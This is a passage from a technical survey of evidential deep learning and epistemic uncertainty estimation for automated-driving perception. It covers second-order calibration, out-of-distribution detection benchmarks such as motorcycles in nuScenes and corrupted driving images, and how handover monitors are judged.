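These requirements concern how uncertainty changes and leave open how large it should be for a given input. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, proposed a target. Draw a fresh training set of *N* examples from the same source, train an ordinary network on it, and record its predicted probability *θ* for an input *x*. Repeating this many times gives a reference distribution:

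$$q_N(\theta \mid x) = P\left(\theta_{D_N}(x) = \theta\right), \qquad D_N \sim P^N$$

Here $D_N$ is the random training set and *P* is the source of the data. Where the training sets determine the answer, the retrained networks agree and the reference distribution is narrow. An evidential network should produce roughly the reference distribution in one pass.

The vacuity an unregularised network produces depends on where the loss takes its average. Amini's regression method averages over the distribution first and then computes the loss. A classifier trained this way would get the same loss for evidence of (9, 9, 9) as for (0, 0, 0), because the expected probabilities are equal. The loss then has many minimisers with very different vacuity, and the random starting weights help determine which one training reaches.

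Sensoy's classifier and the posterior networks compute the loss for each possible set of probabilities, then average those losses. Jürgens and colleagues showed that collapsing the network's predicted distribution to a single point at every training input minimises this average, provided that the loss is convex and the network is flexible enough to represent any distribution at each input. This extends the coin result to networks that take inputs, and to regression and counts.

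Adding a regulariser removes the collapse and usually makes training more stable. Jürgens and colleagues rewrote the regularised problem as a constrained one, in which *λ* fixes the total uncertainty, or "uncertainty budget", that the network may assign across its training examples. An engineer sets this budget by choosing *λ*, but that choice need not reflect how much retrained networks would disagree. They prove only that, for any source of data, there is some *λ* and some input for which the evidential distribution differs from the reference, so a better *λ* could still come close.

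Their experiment is stronger evidence on this point. It has a single input between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of a positive label varies along a sine curve between 0.5 and 0.9. They retrained a small network on 100 fresh data sets to get the reference, then trained evidential versions of the same network. With the averaging outside the loss and no regulariser, the 95% interval nearly vanished. Adding a regulariser with *λ* = 0.01 widened the interval, but it still differed substantially from the reference, especially for inputs above 0.5, where there were no training data. All six values of *λ* tested, from 0 to 0.5, left a relatively large distance to the reference, both inside and outside the training range. With the averaging inside the loss and no regulariser, 40 runs on the same 1,000 examples produced widely varying parameters. Adding a regulariser reduced this variation.

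A one-dimensional curve is much simpler than a road scene, but this kind of comparison needs a known source of data. Doing the same for a real perception network would require collecting a hundred new driving data sets and training the network on each one.

The reference distribution also misses errors that all the retrained networks share. If none of the hundred data sets contains an overturned trailer, all hundred networks might label it as sky, and the reference distribution would be narrow. Jürgens and colleagues therefore do not present the reference distribution as the true epistemic uncertainty. In a 2026 position paper, which Hoarau (2026) discusses in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman criticize current estimation methods mainly for this shared error, or bias.

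### More data, same vacuity

By definition, more data should reduce epistemic uncertainty. Shen and colleagues worked out what a large family of evidential classifiers learns with unlimited data, a fully flexible network and perfect optimisation. If $\boldsymbol{\eta}(x)$ stands for the true class probabilities of an input, the best output is

$$\boldsymbol{\alpha}^*(x) = \mathbf{1} + \frac{\boldsymbol{\eta}(x)}{\lambda}, \qquad S^* = K + \frac{1}{\lambda}, \qquad u^* = \frac{K}{K + 1/\lambda}$$

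The target does not depend on the number of training examples or on anything about the input except its class probabilities. For three classes, the target vacuity is 0.23 if the engineer sets *λ* to 0.1 and 0.03 if *λ* is 0.01. For a given *λ*, it is the same for a common car and a rare rickshaw, if both are in the training distribution.

The closed formula holds for losses based on cross-entropy, including those of the posterior networks. For the squared error, Shen and colleagues also derived a fixed target, but without a closed formula, and their version of the loss penalises all evidence. Sensoy's original penalty exempts evidence for the correct class. If every image of some kind has the same correct label, Sensoy's original loss keeps falling as the evidence for that label rises, so the ideal vacuity is zero regardless of the number of images.

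Shen and colleagues trained four evidential methods, two of them posterior networks, on progressively larger parts of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Test accuracy rose with the amount of data, but the average epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. The aleatoric estimate also changed with *λ*, although the noise in the photographs stayed the same.

One fix is to reduce *λ* as the data set grows. Bengs and colleagues considered this but objected that the uncertainty would then follow an external rule. A more practical problem is that setting *λ* = 1/*N* in the formula for $S^*$ makes the target strength *K* + *N* for every input, so a million pictures of cars would raise the target for the rickshaw as much as for the cars.

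A real network does not reach the target everywhere. Its training data contains few rickshaws, so its evidence for them may well fall short of the target, and that shortfall could be informative. The theorem also does not constrain outputs for inputs outside the training distribution, such as the overturned trailer. Any warning from vacuity in these cases comes from how the network happens to extrapolate or from its incomplete training.

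### What the replies repair

Defenders of evidential learning have responded partly by changing the losses. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares three earlier variants with a new one, GEDL. The changes are easiest to follow with vacuity written as *W*/*S*, where *W* is the strength of the prior, which the original method sets to the number of classes.

| Variant | Change | Problem it addresses |
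|---|---|---|
| R-EDL | Makes *W* an adjustable setting | Poorly scaled uncertainty |
| I-EDL | Regulates evidence with the Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive a distribution is to its parameters | Excessive confidence |
| RED | Rewards evidence for correctly classified examples | Examples stuck at zero evidence |
| GEDL | Lowers *W* from *K* to a constant as evidence grows, and penalises the whole distribution | Design choices without a common theory |

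GEDL also replaces the fixed schedule for the penalty's weight with one that depends on the Dirichlet strength during training.

The variants often separate familiar from unfamiliar images better than the original method does. Liu and colleagues tested this on networks trained on CIFAR-10, using a score that reaches 100 when vacuity separates the two kinds perfectly. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers, the original method scored 79.1, R-EDL 85.0 and GEDL 92.6, with a standard deviation of 6.0 across GEDL's runs. When they were photographs from CIFAR-100, which resemble the training images more closely, R-EDL scored highest at 87.7, followed by GEDL at 85.4 and the original at 84.2. None of the four changes makes vacuity depend on how many relevant examples the network has seen.

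Liu and colleagues largely accept this. Their May 2026 Bayesian reinterpretation separates uncertainty into three parts: noise in the label, uncertainty about the class probabilities for a given set of network weights, and uncertainty about the weights themselves. An evidential network has one fixed set of weights, so it leaves out the third part. They equate vacuity with the second part, which they call distributional uncertainty, and agree with the critics that it need not vanish with unlimited data. This gives the number a consistent meaning, but it no longer measures uncertainty that more data would reduce.

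As support, they show that vacuity closely follows two standard measures of distributional uncertainty. This is weak evidence, because all three come from the same Dirichlet distribution and shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*S*. A comparison with an ensemble is more informative. When Liu and colleagues corrupted test images with snow and other effects, the distributional measures rose together, but the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty changed in a different pattern.

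Shen and colleagues proposed restoring the missing part by training several networks on random subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce the distribution of their predictions. The evidential network therefore learns from a distribution instead of single labels, so a later impossibility proof by Bengs and colleagues, which covers losses that compare a distribution with labels, doesn't apply. The resulting uncertainty shrank as data grew, and the method was among the best at detecting unfamiliar images and its own mistakes. The car still needs only a single pass, and the extra computation happens during training. The method can't correct errors the first networks share, so the trailer remains a problem if none of them has learned anything about trailers.

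The last defence is that vacuity can be useful without being a faithful measure. Jürgens and colleagues concede that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only relative values, and Shen and colleagues accept that evidential networks are efficient detectors that work similarly to the energy score. This defence is strong for a runtime monitor, which only needs to rank inputs correctly.

It does not help a manufacturer who wants to cite the value itself in a safety case. In Shen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, lowering *λ* from 0.1 to 0.0001 generally made unfamiliar images easier to detect. With ten classes, that change lowers the target vacuity of familiar images from 0.5 to 0.001. An engineer who tunes *λ* for better detection can therefore change the network's apparent ignorance five-hundredfold without adding any training images.

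### Calibrating the second number

An ordinary calibration test can't show whether the epistemic estimate is right, because it checks only the predicted probabilities. Multiplying all the Dirichlet parameters of any evidential classifier by ten cuts its vacuity to a tenth but leaves every expected probability unchanged, along with the accuracy and the calibration plot.

Sorting outputs by vacuity and counting the mistakes in each group would show whether mistakes vary with vacuity. But mistakes arise from noise as well as ignorance, so this test can't show which of the two the vacuity reflects.

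Second-order calibration compares the stated epistemic uncertainty with something that repeated labels can reveal. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, define it for two classes, building on a 2025 definition by Ahdritz and colleagues. For each input, the model outputs a pair *s* = (*m*, *σ*²), the mean probability and the epistemic variance. Let $f^*(x)$ be the true probability that input *x* receives the label 1. Then

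$$\eta_1(s) = \mathbb{E}[f^*(X) \mid s], \qquad \eta_2(s) = \mathbb{E}[f^*(X)^2 \mid s]$$

$$\mathrm{CE}_2 = \mathbb{E}\,|\eta_1 - m| + \mathbb{E}\,|\eta_2 - (m^2 + \sigma^2)|$$

The first term is the ordinary calibration error within each group of inputs that share an output. The second measures error in the spread. If both are zero, *σ*² equals the variance of the true probabilities across the group's inputs.

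Suppose a network has to recognise pedestrians in two sets of 100 images, and it gives every image a mean probability of 0.5. The first set shows shapes so blurred that any annotator would be equally likely to choose either label. The second contains 50 clear pedestrians and 50 clear statues, which people distinguish easily but the network has not learned to tell apart.

| | Blurred shapes | Pedestrians and statues |
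|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.5 for each image | 1 for half, 0 for half |
| One annotator chooses "pedestrian" | 50% | 50% |
| Two annotators both choose "pedestrian" | 25% | 50% |
| Aleatoric variance | 0.25 | 0 |
| Epistemic variance | 0 | 0.25 |

With one label per image, the two sets look identical. A second label distinguishes them, because two independent labels for the same image both equal 1 with probability $f^*(x)^2$, and $\eta_2$ averages this probability. Squaring a single label doesn't work, since 0 and 1 are their own squares. The epistemic variance is the share of images labelled "pedestrian" twice minus the square of the share of single labels that are "pedestrian". This gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 in the first set and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 in the second.

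When the mean *m* is calibrated, the epistemic and aleatoric variances add up to *m*(1 − *m*), so a model that gets the mean and the epistemic variance right also gets the aleatoric variance right. The two uncertainties are then said to be jointly calibrated.

A standard two-class evidential network can't give the correct output for the pedestrians and statues. The variance of its probability is highest when it has no evidence (a vacuity of 1), and even then it is only 1/12, or about 0.08, a third of the correct value. Ciosek and colleagues describe a correction, applied after training, that replaces *m* with an estimate of $\eta_1$ and *σ*² with an estimate of $\eta_2 - \eta_1^2$.

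As with ordinary calibration, a model can achieve second-order calibration while giving every image the same output, and achieving it guarantees nothing about objects missing from the test set.

### How much data the tests need

A network with continuous outputs may never produce the same pair of numbers twice, so any test has to pool similar outputs. Ciosek and colleagues add a little random noise to both numbers, which smooths the relationship between outputs and labels enough for simple polynomials to fit it. With *n* double-labelled inputs, the expected error of their estimate shrinks in proportion to $\log^{3/2} n/\sqrt{n}$, and they prove that no method can improve on $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the worst case. Halving the error therefore takes at least about four times as many double-labelled inputs.

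Both results apply to the model with the noise added, which is the version Ciosek and colleagues intend people to deploy. In a car, an evidential network with this noise would no longer give repeatable outputs unless the car also logged its random draws.

Confident outputs matter most for a missed obstacle, and checking them takes many double-labelled regions. Suppose a network gives each of a group of image regions a 0.001 probability of containing an obstacle, and this is correct on average. The cause could be noise, with every region having a one-in-a-thousand chance of being labelled "obstacle". Or one region in a thousand could contain an obstacle that any person would see. Two annotators would both mark an obstacle in about one region per million in the first case and one per thousand in the second. Even in the second case, someone would need to double-label about 3,000 independent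 regions to have a 95% chance of finding one that both annotators marked.

Hoarau offers a test that works with single labels, the Expected Epistemic Calibration Error (EECE). It groups inputs by the model's complete second-order output, meaning the whole distribution over the probability, rather than by the mean alone. Let *r* be the observed frequency of the label in a group and *φ* a probability drawn from the model's distribution, with mean Δ. The test compares the average squared distance between *r* and *φ* with the stated variance. In the ideal case of very small groups, however, the variance cancels:

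$$\mathbb{E}_\varphi\left[(r-\varphi)^2\right] - \mathrm{Var}(\varphi) = (r-\Delta)^2$$

Only the error of the mean within the group remains. A model that passes could multiply its stated variance by ten for every input and still pass, so the test does not establish that the spread is the right size and can't replace repeated labels. It is still stricter than ordinary calibration, because it would detect a model whose predictions of 0.5 were right on average but too low whenever the spread was large.

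Hoarau's experiments converted CIFAR-10 into two-class problems. Monte Carlo dropout and a related method had low errors, and a random forest had the highest error among the methods the test was designed for. The experiments did not include any evidential networks.

Another approach with single labels splits images that have the same output into subgroups by some other feature and compares their label frequencies. This gives a lower limit on the spread of the true probabilities. For example, a network might output 0.5 for a set of shapes, half of them seen in dry weather and half in rain. If 80% of the dry-weather shapes and 20% of the rain shapes are pedestrians, the variance of the true probabilities is at least 0.09. Statisticians call the loss from such hidden differences the grouping loss. The estimated variance depends on finding the right feature, and small subgroups exaggerate it.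 With 25 images in each subgroup, chance alone adds about 0.01.

### Which driving labels can repeat

A manufacturer can get repeated labels for much of perception. Several annotators can classify the same object in a recorded image, mark the edge of the drivable area, or judge whether an indicator is flashing. For distance, a second lidar can measure the same object at almost the same moment. The labels have to be independent. If two annotators start from the same software-proposed label, they will agree too often, and the calculation will count some of the noise as epistemic uncertainty.

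Repeated annotation measures how ambiguous an image is to people. If people always agreed, every true probability would be 0 or 1, and a calibrated *σ*² would equal *m*(1 − *m*). The epistemic estimate would add no information beyond the predicted probability *m*. It adds information only when some scenes are ambiguous to people and others are not.

Even then, that information does little to help spot errors. In a model with perfect second-order calibration, objects with a pedestrian probability of 0.9 are pedestrians 90% of the time, whether *σ*² is high or low. Hoarau proves that the same is true under epistemic calibration. On roads like those in the test set, a monitor could therefore set its threshold on the probability alone and catch as many mistakes as one that also used *σ*². The epistemic part could still help to decide where a handover should go. A remote assistant looking at the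 same camera image could immediately tell the pedestrian from the statue, but would do no better than the network at identifying the blurred shape.

Outcomes in traffic are much harder to repeat. A recording of a pedestrian at a kerb shows only once whether that pedestrian steps out. Annotators can guess what the pedestrian will do, but their guesses aren't observed outcomes. A simulator can restart the scene a thousand times, but the resulting frequencies describe its model of pedestrians. On a test track, engineers can drive past the same overturned trailer twenty times, with slightly different images on each pass. These near-repeats would show whether the network misses that trailer consistently or only from certain angles.

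A collision on a public road happens only once, and so does a drive past an unrecognised trailer in the rain. Once somebody has found the trailer in the recordings, annotators can label it repeatedly, and they will presumably all agree that it is there. Their agreement would show that the network's error was epistemic, but not how many other trailers the network had missed or how often the car will meet one.

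## Does the estimate rise when the road differs from the training data?

The proofs about evidential losses don't establish what a network outputs for an input unlike anything in its training data, so only tests can answer the question. In automated-driving tests, evidential networks detect unfamiliar objects fairly well if their training included stand-ins for such objects. Without stand-ins, they do poorly, usually worse than the entropy of an ordinary softmax. Even the better networks perform less well in heavy snow or when a camera fails.

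### Four ways a road can differ

Weather and sensor faults change the image without changing the correct answer. For example, the correct label for a car is the same in fog as in clear weather. Machine-learning papers call this covariate shift. Vacuity may not rise in fog, because fog removes detail that could make a scene look strange. A lorry hidden by fog may look much like empty road under a grey sky. The training data probably contain many images of empty road like this, so the network could output strong evidence for background.

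A new city or country has different signs, kerbs and vehicles, but most of each image is still familiar. The dangerous differences may be in how the parts are arranged. A British street has ordinary cars, lanes and junctions, even for a network trained only on traffic that keeps right. If the network has learned to recognise these one by one, its evidence may stay high. High evidence would sometimes be justified, because the network may also label them all correctly.

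The main difficulty with unfamiliar objects is feature collapse. A network is trained only to tell its own classes apart, so its inner layers can discard any detail that doesn't help with that. If all that survives of the overturned trailer is a flat grey surface with a straight edge, a stretch of concrete road might produce the same features, and the last layer would be unable to distinguish the two.

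Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) report an extreme version of this failure in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*. They trained four networks on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and tested them on random coloured noise. With ODIN, a detection method that works from the softmax output, one network gave the noise a lower anomaly score than real photographs in about 94% of comparisons. Another network, with the same training data and method, gave the noise the higher score in 99.8% of comparisons. Neither network was evidential, but the result is a reason not to assume that a detection method that works on one architecture will work on another.

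Unusual behaviour by other road users may not raise the perception network's uncertainty estimate. A car driving the wrong way down a motorway still looks like a car, so a network that labels each moment separately would not be expected to produce less evidence for that label. The prediction stage is more likely to register the behaviour, because it uses recent movements. But a prediction network could still spread its probability over familiar paths, such as staying in lane or turning off, and give almost none to the path the driver takes. The driving experiments described below test only perception, so they provide no evidence about this kind of shift.

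### What AUROC measures

Most of these tests report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). To draw the curve, an engineer picks an uncertainty threshold and finds two rates: the share of unfamiliar inputs above the threshold, called the true positive rate (TPR), and the share of familiar inputs above it, called the false positive rate (FPR). Repeating this for every threshold and plotting one rate against the other gives the curve. Apart from ties, the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty *u* than a randomly chosen familiar one:

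$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\left(u(X_{\text{unfamiliar}}) > u(X_{\text{familiar}})\right)$$

A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the uncertainty tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs, as with the random noise. The same calculation can measure how well the uncertainty detects errors, with wrong outputs in place of unfamiliar inputs.

AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainty values, so a high score does not show that the values themselves are right. It also summarises performance across all thresholds, whereas a car has to use one. In the tests by Henriksson and colleagues, a network with an AUROC of 0.87 had to reject 56% of the familiar photographs to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. A different network, tested on a different set of unfamiliar photographs, had a lower AUROC of 0.84 but raised fewer false alarms, rejecting 42% of the familiar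 photographs to catch the same share of unfamiliar ones.

Rarity matters even more on the road. If *π* is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, the share of alarms that are justified is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

AUROC doesn't depend on *π*, the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. A detector with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05 has a precision of 95% when half the inputs are unfamiliar, but only about 2% when one in a thousand is. Researchers therefore often also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is roughly the precision averaged over all detection rates. A random detector gets an AUPR of *π*. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) describes the two measures as complementary, because AUROC summarises separation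 across all thresholds and AUPR focuses on the rarer class.

Neither measure takes account of consequences. An unfamiliar object behind a fence counts as much as one in the car's lane.

### Motorcycles, barriers and deer

The most detailed driving test is the bird's-eye-view benchmark by Yu and colleagues. It uses real recordings from nuScenes (Boston and Singapore) and Lyft (Palo Alto), plus simulated data from CARLA. They compared evidential networks with softmax entropy, the energy score, dropout and three-model ensembles, using three architectures: Lift-Splat-Shoot, Cross-View Transformer and Simple-BEV, which projects grid points into the camera images without estimating depth.

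For the main test on real roads, Yu and colleagues removed every frame containing a motorcycle from the training data. They checked whether the networks assigned higher epistemic uncertainty to grid cells with motorcycles than to ordinary cells. In the CARLA simulator, the unfamiliar object was a deer, and each test scene had forty deer placed at random. Some networks also trained on stand-ins for the unfamiliar objects, such as bicycles.

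The table gives results for finding motorcycles in nuScenes. Motorcycles fill about 0.02% of the cells in the test set, so a random detector would have an AUPR of about 0.0002.

| Method | Stand-ins in training | Lift-Splat-Shoot: AUROC | AUPR | Cross-View Transformer: AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | No | 0.584 | 0.0005 | 0.728 | 0.0006 |
| Ensemble of three | No | 0.385 | 0.0002 | 0.478 | 0.0002 |
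| Evidential, older loss | No | 0.717 | 0.0008 | 0.661 | 0.0005 |
| Energy score | Yes | 0.774 | 0.047 | 0.839 | 0.021 |
| Evidential, older loss | Yes | 0.889 | 0.315 | 0.921 | 0.212 |
| Evidential, complete new method | Yes | 0.929 | 0.335 | 0.928 | 0.269 |

Without stand-ins, no method was good enough to use. The evidential network did best on Lift-Splat-Shoot, but softmax entropy had a higher AUROC in six of the seven combinations of data and architecture for which Yu and colleagues published results, even when each method used its better loss. This weakens the claim that vacuity captures something a softmax misses.

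The ensemble's scores are odd. If all three networks confidently treated a motorcycle as background, they would disagree very little, and an AUROC near 0.5 would be unsurprising. But a score of 0.385 means they disagreed less over motorcycles than over ordinary cells, which were mostly empty background. Yu and colleagues' only explanation is that the ensemble cannot learn from stand-ins. Until the cause is known, the result is weak evidence against ensembles in general.

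Training with stand-ins for unfamiliar objects made a large difference, and it helped evidential networks more than it helped the energy score. But a bicycle is very similar to the motorcycle it stood in for, so Yu and colleagues ran a harder test, with traffic cones, pushable objects and motorcycles as stand-ins for roadside barriers. The AUPR of the complete method fell from 0.335 to 0.215 on Lift-Splat-Shoot and from 0.269 to 0.153 on Cross-View Transformer. When they replaced the deer with a kangaroo in the simulator, the AUPR fell by nearly half on both architectures. For the estimate to rise at an overturned trailer, engineers would have to include something similar in training, and if they had thought of that, they could have added trailers themselves. Manchingal and colleagues similarly criticize evidential methods that need unfamiliar data for training, because such data may be unavailable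 or inadequate. They argue for a rival family of methods, but the barrier and kangaroo results support this criticism.

Even the best network in the table would trigger many false alarms. Each frame is a grid of 40,000 cells, of which about eight on average contain part of a motorcycle. To catch 95% of the motorcycle cells, the complete method on Lift-Splat-Shoot had to flag 21.9% of the ordinary ones. That is nearly 8,800 false alarms per frame for fewer than eight correct ones, a precision below 0.1%, even though the AUROC is 0.929. The AUPR of 0.335 shows that a stricter threshold would be much more precise, but it would miss more of the motorcycle cells.

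The two measures can also lead a designer to choose different settings. When Yu and colleagues varied the weight on the stand-in examples, a weight of 0.1 gave the highest AUROC (0.860) and a weight of 0.005 gave the highest AUPR (0.225). At 0.1 the AUPR was only 0.054, and the network found vehicles less accurately, with an overlap score of 0.259 against 0.357.

Converting camera images into a grid adds errors. In a side experiment with simulated animals, Yu and colleagues computed evidential uncertainty in the camera images, then projected it onto the grid using the simulator's exact geometry. The AUPR was 0.47 in the images and 0.07 on the grid, probably because the uncertain region in an image extends past the animal's edges and perspective stretches the excess over a long strip of ground. A handover monitor might therefore work better with the uncertainty from the camera images, although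 the planner needs it on the grid.

### Snow, failed cameras and another company's cars

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration got worse as test images moved further from the training data. Later papers still copy their test. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) repeated it on CIFAR-10, a heavily corrupted version of CIFAR-10, and photographs of house numbers, comparing a single network, dropout, and ensembles of four. It reports results close to the earlier ones on both normal and corrupted images, despite using a somewhat different network and a much shorter training run. It did not test an evidential network.

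Yu and colleagues used nuScenes-C, a version of the nuScenes driving dataset with artificial weather and camera faults. They trained Cross-View Transformer on the clean recordings, with bicycles as stand-ins, and tested it at three levels of severity. The table gives AUROC at the most severe level. The error columns show whether the network is less sure in cells it gets wrong, so they use the predicted probability rather than vacuity.

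| Condition | Motorcycles: energy score | Motorcycles: evidential | Errors: energy network | Errors: evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.860 | 0.928 | 0.955 | 0.934 |
| Motion blur | 0.739 | 0.833 | 0.864 | 0.867 |
| Fog | 0.803 | 0.823 | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| Snow | 0.792 | 0.676 | 0.826 | 0.754 |
| Failed cameras | 0.623 | 0.663 | 0.796 | 0.813 |
| Lost frames | 0.499 | 0.559 | 0.728 | 0.826 |

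In snow, the evidential network lost much of its ability to find motorcycles, and the energy score, which had been worse on clean images, overtook it. With lost frames, both performed close to chance. Across the 21 published combinations of fault and severity, the energy-trained network's ordinary probabilities ranked errors better than the evidential network's in 13 and tied in one. The evidential network's advantage is therefore in finding unfamiliar objects, and that advantage shrinks or disappears in some of the conditions where a driver would most want a warning.

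These scores compare cells within the same kind of corrupted image, so they do not show whether vacuity rises overall in snow. If snow doubled the vacuity of every cell, AUROC would stay the same. An overall rise could still be a useful sign that the car should slow down or hand over. Liu and colleagues found that evidential uncertainty increased with snow and other corruptions on small photographs, but this does not show how large the increase would be in a driving network. Yu and colleagues also give no calibration error for the corrupted driving images, so their tests do not extend the 2019 finding to evidential networks.

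The separate results for different simulated towns and types of weather are of little use for judging how the method would behave in a new city, because the simulated training data already included the same towns and weather. The published weather results also probably contain a copying error, since the complete evidential method has identical scores for finding deer, to three decimals, in four conditions (cloudy noon, wet noon, soft rain at noon and clear sunset).

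Durasov and colleagues came closer to simulating a new city. They trained three-dimensional object detectors on nuScenes and used recordings from Waymo, a developer of driverless cars, as the unfamiliar scenes. They tested two versions of FocalFormer3D, one with lidar alone and one with lidar and cameras, and a simpler lidar detector called DeformFormer3D. They also tested whether uncertainty could identify badly placed boxes, meaning those whose overlap with the real object was below 0.3. The values are again AUROC, and each ensemble has five networks.

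| Detector | Waymo scenes: ensemble | Waymo scenes: evidential | Badly placed boxes: ensemble | Badly placed boxes: evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FocalFormer3D, lidar | 0.506 | 0.628 | 0.592 | 0.633 |
| FocalFormer3D, lidar and cameras | 0.537 | 0.769 | 0.548 | 0.615 |
| DeformFormer3D, lidar | 0.662 | 0.581 | 0.566 | 0.623 |

The evidential version of FocalFormer3D recognised Waymo scenes better than the ensemble and all the other methods, but with DeformFormer3D, a simpler detector, the ensemble did best. Durasov and colleagues suggest that DeformFormer3D produces less detailed features, which would limit what the evidential layer can do. That could be right, but they did not test it.

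Even the positive results are modest. An AUROC of 0.628 means that uncertainty was higher for the unfamiliar scene in about 63 of 100 random pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar scene. A monitor that worked this poorly on single scenes would not make driving safer in any city, though it might do better over a longer drive by averaging many scenes from the same place. The Waymo cars also had a different lidar and detection range, so the change of sensor alone could have raised the uncertainty. Isolating the effect of the city would require driving the same car with the same sensors in both places.

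For objects the detector missed completely, Durasov and colleagues report an improvement of about 5% over other uncertainty methods, using a separate output layer they trained for this purpose.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Finding Waymo scenes and finding badly placed boxes are different tasks. One is about whether the input resembles the training data, the other about whether the output is correct. On the motorway, all four combinations can occur:

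| | Output correct | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | An ordinary lorry in daylight, which the network marks as a vehicle | An ordinary car, half hidden behind a lorry, which the network misses |
| **Unfamiliar input** | An overturned trailer, which the network marks as an obstacle | An overturned trailer, which the network marks as road |

A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs perfectly would trigger in both trailer cases and in neither of the other two. It would interrupt automated driving even when perception had handled the trailer correctly, and it would not trigger for the hidden car.

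Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this makes unfamiliarity the wrong target for a safety monitor. Their alternative starts from the model's scope, the set of inputs on which the network is correct:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Here *f* is the network and $\Omega$ gives the correct answer. The ideal monitor rejects every input outside $D_f$, whether or not it resembles the training data. $D_f$ depends on the network, so retraining the network changes what its monitor should reject, whereas the set of familiar inputs depends only on the task and the training data.

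They also object that nobody can say exactly where familiar inputs end. In one of their examples, a network classifies 93.7% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. Increasing the brightness by a factor of 2 lowers this to 80.4%, a factor of 3 to 55.2% and a factor of 4 to 37.9%. Any of these factors could serve as the boundary. If a researcher chose 2, a monitor that perfectly distinguished brightened photographs from originals would have an AUROC of 1 for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Among 1,000 originals and 1,000 brightened copies, the network would make 63 and 196 errors respectively. By rejecting all the copies, the monitor would catch 196 of the 259 errors, or 76%, but would also reject 804 correct answers.

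Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors on 54 combinations of network and unfamiliar data, including new classes, altered images and deliberate attacks. They found that very good results at detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety, and that the monitor with the best such results is not necessarily the best at catching the network's errors. The monitors improved when they were fitted only to training images that the network classified correctly, which makes sense because a monitor fitted to all the training images will accept some that the network got wrong.

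The driving results show the same reversal as their tests on small photographs. On Lift-Splat-Shoot without stand-ins, the older evidential method came first at finding motorcycles but last at finding errors, where its AUROC was 0.819 and every non-evidential method scored at least 0.905. On DeformFormer3D, the ensemble was better at recognising Waymo scenes, and the evidential detector was better at finding badly placed boxes. A manufacturer that compared methods on only one of these tests could choose the wrong method for its purpose.

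Later papers on monitors mostly accept the argument. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses errors as the target when setting thresholds. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitors to landing aircraft by camera, calls unfamiliarity a rough proxy for errors at best. It also describes monitors that check for errors without measuring familiarity. One of them flags objects with an implausible size or position, labels that change from frame to frame, and objects that suddenly vanish. If perception detected the trailer in some frames and lost it in others, such a monitor could trigger without any estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

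*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls out-of-distribution detection "often a misnomer", because it is unclear whether the relevant distribution is, say, the training images of runways or all feasible images of runways. It instead counts an input as familiar only if similar predictions come from the models that the whole training set-up, including the architecture and optimiser, could produce. This rules out an input that one trained network happens to get right by luck. Like an ensemble, though, this definition misses any error that all the models share.

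Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that uncertainty is a poor way to find unfamiliar inputs. A blurred shape in ordinary traffic can have high uncertainty even though the training data contain thousands like it, and the trailer can have low uncertainty because it looks like road. Measuring distance between features has the same problem, because an input can be far from the training examples without being of a new kind. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models, epistemic uncertainty and training on unfamiliar examples do not remove this mismatch. Their conclusion is compatible with the benefit of stand-ins in the driving benchmark, where bicycles helped the network to find motorcycles, but only by teaching it about one kind of unfamiliar object.

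*Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (2026) measured how closely changes in a model's internal features track changes in its decisions. The model computes a hazard score by comparing road images with written descriptions of hazardous and normal scenes. Corrupting an image shifted both the features and the score, but the two shifts were only weakly to moderately correlated, and the correlation was much weaker for fog and for hidden objects. The corruptions that most threatened the decision were not necessarily those that moved the features furthest, so a monitor that measured only the distance from familiar features could underestimate how much fog affects the decision.

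Catching errors is the better target for a handover monitor, but it is harder to test on unfamiliar roads. Guérin and colleagues note that errors are easy to count on a labelled data set. If that data set contains no overturned trailers, a monitor can catch every error in it and still fail to flag one on the road. Tests with deliberately unfamiliar objects are therefore still useful, as long as the tester also records whether the network's output was wrong. A correct output for an unfamiliar object may also justify a handover if the manufacturer has no evidence that the network would be correct the next time.

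## How is a handover threshold chosen, and what does it cost?

A monitor can rank scenes correctly by danger and still be useless if its handover threshold is in the wrong place. A threshold that is too low keeps interrupting safe driving with handover requests, while one that is too high can let the car drive into a hazard, such as a trailer, without requesting a handover. The right value depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

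### The decision rule

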